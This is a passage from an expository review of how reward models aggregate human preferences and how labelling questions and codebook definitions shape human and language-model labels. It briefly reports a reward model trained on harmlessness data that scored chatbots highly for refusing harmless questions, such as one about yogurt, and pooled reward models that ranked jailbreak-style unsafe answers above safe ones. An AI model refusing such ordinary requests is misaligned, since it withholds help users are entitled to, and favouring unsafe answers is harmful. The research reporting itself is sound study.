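The refusal gets the highest score even though detailed help beats it in 60% of direct comparisons. Detailed help scores highest only when more than two thirds of the data is collected under the helpfulness criterion. For pooled classification labels, the result changed at one half, as it would here without the gibberish answers. The outcome therefore depends on which other answers the developer collected.

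The ranking also depends on how developers clean the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce several raters' votes on a pair to one majority label before training. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Detailed help wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

Raters can exploit the Borda count by voting insincerely. If the helpfulness raters pretended to prefer gibberish to the refusal, the refusal's total would fall to 0.8 and detailed help would win.

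All of this describes an ideal reward model. A real one has to score millions of answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this constraint, a simple linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

### When the scores match average benefit

A developer might want the scores to reflect how much each answer benefits people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers correctly by this standard if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Raters who are equally careless about all answers meet this condition, except when their errors follow certain unusual patterns.

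The condition fails when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that seeing this information costs 80% of users 1 unit, because it wastes their time, and brings the other 20% a gain of 10. The average gain is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

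Yet 80% of comparisons go against the information, so its score ends up 1.39 below that of an answer without it.

A better algorithm would not solve this. If the gain were 3 instead of 10, the average would be −0.2, and the information would do more harm than good. The comparisons would stay the same, so an algorithm trained only on comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases and be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no such algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data.

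Majority support doesn't guarantee the right order either. In another of their examples, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. But b gets the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to c, while only 60% prefer a to b or a to c.

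A few people with extreme preferences can dominate average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence, which is a disadvantage for students who need a grant but could be an advantage in other cases.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this can reduce average utility. It assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a rater's probability of picking the better of two answers depends on the difference in utility and on a sharpness parameter β. At β = 5, a rater picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time. If each rater supplies one comparison, the paper's formula implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. RLHF can do much worse, especially when the chatbot has to stay close to its original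 behaviour.

Nash learning, which looks for the mix of answers that performs best against its strongest alternative, achieves nearly the best possible worst-case guarantee. But even Nash learning would leave out the grant information, because the answer without it wins the only comparison.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted the strength of preferences in new data with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer raters chose. Raters said each judgment took about 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer.

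Answers to this question could distinguish a gain of 10 from a gain of 3. But the students who most need a grant have the least money to offer, and nobody had to pay what they offered. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's own spread, which should reduce the effect of wealth.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested mixed criteria on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For one part, paid workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the other, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so a developer who wants harmlessness reverses those labels. The core set has 44,000 comparisons of the first kind and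 42,000 of the second. When someone pools the two parts without recording which criterion workers used for each comparison, the criterion becomes hidden context.

With the original labels, the criterion was not very well hidden. Most requests in the harmlessness part were provocations, so the inputs carried traces of their source, and Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their models could recognise the type of request and apply the matching criterion. To remove this clue, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

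They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. To test safety, they used 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to requests designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that workers found more helpful.

| Training data | Unsafe answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
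|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the pooled data kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the unsafe answer higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the model trained only on harmlessness data. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that pooling competing criteria is one cause of unsafe behaviour.

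The result fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much harm the original dataset does, because the relabeling deliberately hid the criterion. The pooled model also took about half as many training steps on harmlessness comparisons as the harmlessness-only model, which could explain part of the gap. The test covers reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained using those models.

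Experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that capable models handle mixed preference data well when the request shows which criterion applies. Reward models trained on only one criterion did far worse than chance on the other, but large models trained on both did well on both. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that large models may be better at first identifying the kind of request, an ability that can't help when the request doesn't indicate the criterion.

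### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A large σ pulls the prediction toward 50%. An answer gets a large σ if it loses to weak answers and beats strong ones more often than its mean would suggest. A second, "categorical" version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

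The explained variance is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The method attributes the rest, which is variation within answers, to hidden context. In the normal version, the explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the pooled data. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since the pooled data had the lowest value in each. But 0.53 is the value for pooled data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other, so a value means little without a comparable model trained on one criterion.

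The developer can also rank answers cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Suppose an unsafe answer has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and a safe one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but the safe answer ranks higher by 1st percentile, at about −0.7 compared with −3.7.

Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their estimated scores instead of the mean reduced how often the categorical model scored unsafe answers higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. The normal-distribution model's rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but its helpfulness accuracy dropped by two points. Both models did worse than the ordinary pooled model's 25.1% when ranked by the mean, so the improvement comes from ranking by the 1st percentile.

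Caution works in this test because the answer that raters disagree about is also the one to avoid. But caution would fail the students who need a grant. The low end of the range for the grant information is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out. When the developer knows which criterion each rater used, it is more direct to train a reward model for each criterion and decide how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method is for cases where nobody recorded the criterion.

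### Whether training still pools criteria

Researchers now often treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) scores them with two models, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a separate reward model for each objective. Pooling across raters is still common, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes fitting one reward model to everyone's judgments as the standard procedure. These papers cover published methods, and companies may train their latest chatbots differently.

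Combining preference datasets can bring the problem back, because their raters may reward different traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits raters rewarded in three datasets. Raters in two of them favoured more polite answers (strengths of 0.14 and 0.15), while raters in the third, from a general chatbot arena, barely did (0.01). The arena's raters also showed almost no preference for less harmful answers.

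Separate reward models don't help if the labels for one criterion are themselves a mixture. Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, hoping for diverse data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had in effect chosen as the more harmless:

- 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained helpfully why the topic was harmful.
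- 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7% were still harmful, and the alternative was worse.

A comparison shows only which answer is less harmful, but a developer may treat the winner as an example of harmless behaviour, which is a different category. This may be why, in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a reward model trained on the harmlessness data gave high scores to chatbots that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

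### Different values or different readings

Two raters who disagree about which answer is more helpful may want different things from a chatbot, or they may understand "helpful" differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of three raters, one of whom takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. A developer might handle differences in values by personalising the chatbot or choosing a fair voting rule, but should handle differences in interpretation by fixing the question, for instance with a written policy.

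Checking whether raters are consistent won't show whether they differ in taste or in how they understand the criterion, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between pairs of stories and often disagreed, though for six of the seven readers, some single quality tracked their overall choices fairly well. Their comments showed that some put clarity first and others emotional immediacy. That could be a difference in taste or in what they took a "better" story to be.

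Consistency checks are more useful for finding raters who have no settled view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, but they found inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements by cause, using 100 examples from each of two datasets. Some arose because the request was unclear and each answer addressed a different valid interpretation. Others came from differing tastes in length and format, or differing views about when a chatbot should refuse. A clearer request would settle the first kind but not necessarily the others.

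Raters may disagree because they hold different values or because they interpret the question differently. One way to tell which is to replace the vague word with one of its meanings and ask again. If raters who disagreed about "helpful" agree on which answer gives steps the user can follow, they had been interpreting the question differently. If they still disagree, the cause may be values, carelessness or remaining ambiguity in the new wording. The two kinds of disagreement can overlap, since a person's values may influence how they interpret the question.

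Annotators compared answers on helpfulness in one part of HH-RLHF and on harmfulness in the other. One person could consistently judge an answer both more helpful and more harmful than another, so the two sets of labels can differ without any disagreement between annotators. In a reward model trained on both parts, the weight of each criterion depends partly on how many comparisons it has. Chehbouni and colleagues put helpfulness at about 73% of the full dataset. That share reflects how Anthropic collected the data and doesn't show how much a chatbot should value helpfulness over safety.

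## Experiments that change the question put to human labellers

Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and the manager wants software to enforce the ban from photographs. The manager could train it on labels from people who saw the policy and said whether each dog broke it. Or people who had never seen the policy could answer a separate yes-or-no question about each feature, and a program could record a violation if any answer was yes. The policy depends only on those three features, so both methods ought to produce the same labels.

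Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking labellers whether an item has certain features produces different judgments from asking whether it breaks a rule against those features. They compared the two questions in four invented settings, each with 2,000 photographs or comments and a rule that an item broke if it had any one of three features.

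| Setting | Features that break the rule | Mean absolute difference between the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points |
| Meals | High sugar content; much fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Pets | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

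For each item, 20 people answered the feature questions without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer.

The feature questions produced more violation labels in every setting. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 20 people might say a dog looks aggressive while only 8 of 20 say it breaks a ban on aggressive dogs, which would reverse the majority label.

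The gap in one direction is better evidence than the absolute differences in the table, which also include chance variation. If half of all people would call an item a violation under either method, two groups of 20 would still differ by about 12 points on average.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the feature group disagreed with the rest of that group, the share was 63.3%. Chance alone could explain the 3.5%, since a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when the groups don't really differ. With only 20 people in each group, the test could also miss moderate differences, such as 10 votes against 15. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the shares would probably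 be lower in an ordinary collection.

### Other explanations for the gap

People who read the rule also learned what the labels were for, and "high skin exposure" may mean something different at an office than at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore gave a third group the feature questions along with the purpose. For pets, they asked about features of dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's labels still differed significantly from the rule group's in all four settings. For meals and pets, knowing the purpose did not significantly change the feature answers. For comments, it raised the share of items labelled differently from the rule group's verdicts from about 4% to 10%.

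The researchers also tried asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule, and asking about the features before the verdict instead of after. Neither change made a significant difference, but both checks used only a subsample, so they could have missed a small effect.

Combining answers could account for part of the gap, because someone who answers three feature questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each, 14% of harmless items would be labelled as violations. But the rule group was also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present, and combining answers can't explain that.

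The researchers did not randomly assign people to groups, which weakens the design. They released batches of work for one condition after another and barred people from doing a second condition in the same setting. Among participants who reported their age and gender, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for both.

In Zewe's *Study*, a news report from MIT, Balagopalan says the team did not explicitly test why the answers differ. The paper suggests people give the item the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate. If so, "aggressive" has a higher threshold when a penalty depends on it, and dogs that fall between the two thresholds are contested cases even though the word is the same. Varying the penalty while keeping the rule fixed would test this.

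### Effects on trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on the rule group's verdicts for new items. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data, or removing 50% to 95% of it. These comparisons apply only to datasets of this size, since more data would reduce the harm from random noise but not from the mismatch.

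The evidence is weakest for comments. For some comment models, the loss of accuracy was statistically significant in an unpaired test but not in a paired one. Switching from feature labels to rule labels improved the accuracy of ALBERT, a small language model, by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using the larger BERT improved it by only 2.1%. But the gain from switching labels was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and which of the two models did better varied with their random starting points.

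All these tests treat the rule group's verdicts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such software is meant to reproduce human judgments. A school might disagree and prefer the feature labels if it wants to catch every meal with a lot of fried food, including those a lenient person would let through. For that school, a model trained on the rule group's verdicts would miss violations. The paper does not settle whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it.

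Perspective API is one of the paper's examples of factual labels being used to judge violations. If the leniency found in the experiment carries over, a site that removes everything above a fixed score will remove some comments its own moderators would have allowed.

### Personal opinion or fixed standard

Balagopalan and colleagues gave neither of their groups much guidance on unclear words such as "aggressive". Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of detailed guidance in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 British workers into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

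| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members. People who received this definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions did, and the two groups disagreed about mostly the same posts.

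The detailed guidelines probably explain most of the improvement, but the group that got them was also told to disregard personal feelings, and the short-definition group was not. The guidelines also had more room than usual to improve agreement, because the researchers chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Guidelines that drew the boundary of hate speech in a strange but clear place could also produce a high kappa.

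Röttger and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" labelling, which asks people for their own views, from "prescriptive" labelling, which asks everyone to apply one standard. They recommend choosing one deliberately. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for questions of fact and "normative" for questions about whether something breaks a rule. They therefore count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive, since people say whether a post is hateful without judging a violation. By Röttger and colleagues' definitions, the group that read the pet policy is hard to place. Everyone had the same rule, which sounds prescriptive, but each person decided what counted as aggressive. "Descriptive" is thus a category name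 with two definitions, and the definitions concern separate choices that a dataset's makers can combine:

| | People interpret doubtful words themselves | Detailed guidelines interpret them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature present? | Balagopalan and colleagues' feature group; Röttger and colleagues' opinion and short-definition groups | Röttger and colleagues' guidelines group |
| Does the item break a rule? | Balagopalan and colleagues' rule group | Neither experiment |

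The rows differ only slightly, because meeting the criteria for hate speech is close to breaking a rule against it. Professional moderators belong in the empty cell, since they apply a long policy and know that their decision can get a post removed. Detailed guidelines might make them less lenient by leaving less doubt to resolve in the writer's favour, but these experiments can't confirm that.

### The same definitions on different screens

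The layout of a labelling form can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans, who all read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. One layout had both categories on a single screen, two put them on successive screens, and two had people label all their tweets for one category before starting on the other. Across the layouts, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

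These ranges of about seven points are close to the gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found for clothing and comments. Their two groups also saw different forms, one with three questions per item and the other with four. This difference could explain some of the smaller gaps, although the larger ones for meals and pets would be harder to explain this way.

Kern and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels from each layout and tested it on the labels from all five. The models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that the layouts did not each produce a distinct boundary that a model could learn. The models' hate-speech predictions also agreed with each other more closely (0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the layouts' majority labels did (0.48 to 0.60). Each layout had only three labels per tweet, so much of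 the disagreement between layouts was probably chance, which training averaged out.

Offensive language was an exception, as the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four models than they did with each other. Balagopalan and colleagues found a more consistent effect, with feature-trained models predicting too many violations in all four settings. But they tested only on the rule group's labels, so their results can't show whether these models would have done better on feature labels.

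### Differences over common nouns

People can also interpret the same question differently. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews earlier work that found low agreement about what falls under a concept and what defines it.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied this with ten common animals and ten American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one target word, such as "finch", and asked which of two others, such as "whale" and "penguin", was more similar to it. Each person judged 36 pairs twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time, so people were not simply guessing.

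Reliability between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. Marti and colleagues take the average to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, and *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) repeats this reading. The figures must come from some measure other than the plain rate of matching answers, because on a question with two options, randomly paired members of a large group match at least about half the time, however the group splits. The rate of matching answers may therefore be higher than the reported reliability.

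The main analysis doesn't depend on that figure. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people with similar answers into groups, each representing one version of the concept. The model allowed for inconsistent answers and favoured fewer groups unless the data justified more. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of the concept for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians.

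In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and their answers produced similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but opinion was split on whether seals are graceful.

Participants didn't expect this much variation. They typically guessed that about two thirds of people would share their answer, even on questions where almost nobody did. Someone who writes a labelling form may make the same mistake and assume that a familiar word needs no definition.

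However, Marti and colleagues' questions did not test whether people disagree about what belongs in the category, so these numbers don't show how many definitions a labelled dataset would contain. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still label exactly the same photographs "finch".

### Separating the causes of disagreement

Chew and colleagues offer a way to study disagreement without changing the question. Their framework separates the effects of difficult items from those of people's stable habits and momentary lapses. They applied it to 500 items from a language task. Four people read pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and reason was valid, without being told whose it was.

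This allowed the researchers to define an error in two ways, and the main source of variation depended on the definition. The figures are standard deviations on the log-odds scale, so larger numbers mean that error rates varied more between items or people.

| What counts as an error | Variation between items | Variation between people |
|---|---|---|
| A label that departs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
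| A label that its own author later rejects | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others, partly because Chew and colleagues used the same annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. But the odds that people would later reject their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People who disagreed therefore tended to stand by their own readings, as we would expect if they were applying different but stable definitions.

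The researchers also analysed who accepted whose labels. If everyone is trying to measure one shared truth, most of the variation should come from difficult items. If each person has their own truth, more should come from the people and from pairs who understand each other well. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between the people who had written the labels.

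Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but the last analysis gives only mixed support. Items account for about four times as much variance as pairs. The judges may have differed because some were stricter about the quality of a reason, not because they understood the categories differently. The 16 pairs also include each person judging their own labels, so a tendency to accept one's own reasoning would look like a special understanding between two people. Four people are too few to estimate how much people in general vary. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared shortcuts or training could also produce agreement within pairs.

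### Cause and its limits

Röttger et al. and Kern et al. randomly assigned people to different instructions or screens, so they could attribute differences beyond chance to what people saw. Balagopalan et al. recruited their groups in successive batches, so they can draw a similar conclusion with somewhat less certainty. But each experiment changed several things at once, so identifying the cause more precisely would require a narrower comparison, such as giving two groups the same guidelines and telling only one that a violation carries a penalty.

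The participants were also mostly paid online workers with nothing at stake. Balagopalan and colleagues recruited only Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada, and suggest that such workers may vary less than raters in general. Zewe reports that the team wants to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. Experts may disagree too, as scientists did about the nature of science in *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*.

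The experiments also don't show how often developers train models on answers to the wrong question. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that using factual labels for verdicts is standard practice, but they found few public descriptions of how companies collect their labels. Academic papers often omit these details too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported releasing guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks and training the raters for 18.7%. Without the guidelines or the exact question, someone who reuses a dataset may be unable to tell whether its raters were describing the items or judging them against a rule.

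## Experiments that change the definition given to a language model

Researchers can now label data without human raters or a training set by writing a definition into a language model's prompt and having the model label each item. The labels may still not match the definition, even though the prompt states it. The category's name also appears throughout the text the model was trained on, and the model may label items by the name's usual meaning there.

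Political scientists use codebooks to decide which events count as protests. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that two well-known codebooks define "protest" differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a general scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on the familiar sense of "protest" will label supportive rallies the same way under both codebooks, so it must be wrong under one. Its accuracy could still look good under both, because the familiar sense and the two definitions agree on most reports. To find out whether a model applies the definition it was given or the familiar sense, an experimenter has to create cases where the two lead to different labels.

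### The definition swap test

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this by attaching each definition to a different name. One of their three datasets sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, and its codebook defines a riot as, roughly, a violent clash between sizeable groups. Suppose the experimenters attach that definition to the name ASSASSINATION and move every other definition too (this pairing is invented). The model then receives a report of two student groups fighting in the street, which human coders had labelled RIOT. There are three ways to score its answer:

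- ASSASSINATION follows the definition in the prompt.
- RIOT keeps the original pairing of name and meaning.
- TERRORISM, any other name or an unusable answer matches neither.

The main model was Mistral-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). It labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten rearrangements.

| Texts | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original pairing | Neither |
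|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 33.45% |
| Political violence reports | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 66.20% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 66.51% |

The rates for following the definition are close to chance. A model that picked names at random would match the moved definition for 12.5% of the protest reports, 8.3% of the violence reports and 2% of the manifesto sentences.

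Mistral makes many mistakes even with an unaltered codebook. Its F1 scores, weighted by category size, were 0.64 for protests, 0.55 for violence and 0.42 for manifestos. A model that applied the moved definitions as well as the unmoved ones should therefore have followed them roughly that often, rather than 100% of the time.

The definitions did affect the answers, though. Given only the category names, Mistral reached an F1 of 0.44 on the violence reports. Given misplaced definitions, it kept the original pairing for only 21% of the reports, and two thirds of its answers matched neither the original pairing nor the new one.

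Larger models did somewhat better. Llama-3.3-70B followed the definition for 24.5% of the protest reports and 24.5% of the violence reports, but for none of the manifesto sentences. In each dataset, it still kept the original pairing at least about twice as often as it followed the definition. This comparison used only 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement.

Mishra and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which they swapped the definitions of ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM and left the other ten unchanged. Mistral's F1 was 0.25 when scored against the swapped definitions, compared with 0.55 under the original codebook. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.70. About half of the reports belong to those two categories, and a model that did not use the swapped definitions would have got most of those reports wrong. Llama's score therefore suggests that it applied the swap to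 many of them.

### Higher accuracy without closer adherence

When prompting works poorly, a common remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task. Halterman and Keith, who prepared the three datasets, fine-tuned Mistral on about 21,000 coded violence reports, with the codebook in every training prompt, and raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. The gain was smaller for protests (0.65 to 0.72), and the score for manifestos improved but was still low (0.15 to 0.38).

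Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B, on each dataset and repeated the swap test. Ordinary F1 improved in all six cases, as did agreement with the original pairing, which rose by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the moved definitions fell by 3 to 4 points on protests for both models, rose by 2 points for Llama on manifestos, and showed no clear change in the other three cases. Someone choosing between versions by F1 would therefore pick the fine-tuned one every time, though in five of the six cases it showed no clear improvement in following changed definitions.

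A possible explanation is that each name goes with the same kind of text throughout fine-tuning, so a model can reduce its errors without using the definitions. This is a problem only when someone revises the definition or when the original coders departed from the written rules, because the fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce the old labels.

A more detailed codebook can also improve accuracy without making a model follow it reliably. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, studied 1,033 examples from news reports in which one political actor does something to another. The codebook makes fine distinctions. A prisoner who announces a hunger strike against the security forces threatens them, one who carries it out protests, and one who ends it after negotiations yields. He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave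 them increasing amounts of guidance:

| Guidance in the prompt | Average F1 over 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing any definitions. This changed 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 examples. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many answers became wrong as became right. The accuracy score therefore didn't show how much the labels depended on the order of the entries.

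He and colleagues also ran a swap test, and F1 against the swapped definitions was low, between 0.064 and 0.191 depending on the prompting method. In one case, they attached the definition of a threat to the name AID. Given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, the model still answered THREATEN instead of AID.

### Whether the models can use definitions at all

Halterman and Keith tested whether these failures occur because small models cannot find the right passage in a long codebook. They gave models a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asked for its name. Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B did well, and they also named the correct categories for the codebook's own examples. The models evidently found it easier to locate a definition than to apply it to a new report.

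Replacing the familiar names with neutral ones, such as LABEL_1, prevents the name from conflicting with the definition. With neutral names, the models tested by He and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.566 when given short definitions and 0.519 when given the fullest codebook. They scored only 0.152 when given one labelled example per category but no full definitions, so much of the performance came from the definitions. When the researchers attached misleading names to the same definitions, F1 fell to 0.105 and 0.081.

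Part of that fall may come from the prompts, because He and colleagues changed the name at the head of each entry but left the original names in the instructions and in some of the definitions. The swapped prompts, unlike the neutral ones, also kept sample answers with the original names. A model could therefore have been responding to contradictory instructions as well as to the familiar meaning of a word.

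Halterman and Keith also found worse performance with neutral or swapped names. In another experiment, they removed parts of the violence codebook one after another. When only names and one-sentence definitions remained, removing the definitions improved Mistral's score. They found similar shortcuts when they read a sample of Mistral's answers. Mistral labelled a manifesto sentence supporting more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. It also chose RALLY for a news report that had the word "rally" in its first sentence but described what the codebook calls a demonstration.

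### Examples that carry the old definition

Many systems add labelled examples to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new item, and these examples can contradict the definitions given there. Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label but left the original labels on the examples. Mistral's F1 against the moved definitions was between 0.02 and 0.03 in all three datasets. When they relabelled the same examples to match the moved definitions, F1 rose to 0.49 for manifestos, 0.50 for protests and 0.70 for violence, so the model could pair labels with unfamiliar definitions when the examples were labelled that way.

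The model may have copied the labels of similar texts rather than applied the new definitions. Mishra and colleagues tested how well copying alone would work. In the ordinary task, with nothing swapped, they used the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model. On manifestos and violence, this recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral had gained from the examples.

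Mislabeled examples can also override a codebook's correct definitions. The researchers swapped the labels ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM in the examples but left the definitions unchanged. Mistral then switched to the other label for 65% of the test reports it had previously placed in either category, and Llama-3.3-70B did so for 79%. When the swapped labels were welfare and environmentalism, two categories for manifestos, the figures were only 26% and 9%. A company that rewrites its definition of "harmful" but leaves its old examples in the prompt could therefore keep enforcing much of the old definition.

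### The objection that a swapped name is an odd instruction

A low score on the swap test may partly reflect a reasonable guess about what the researcher meant. A person who read in a codebook that fights between crowds count as "assassination" would suspect a printing error. Keeping the word's usual meaning could be a sensible response, especially since the prompt doesn't explain the change.

The test also renames the categories without changing their boundaries, so all the riots still belong together under another name. In a definitional mismatch, the category keeps its name but its boundary changes. For example, "protest" might no longer include supportive rallies. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models can learn new boundaries. A model might refuse to call a riot an assassination but still exclude supportive rallies from "protest" when told to.

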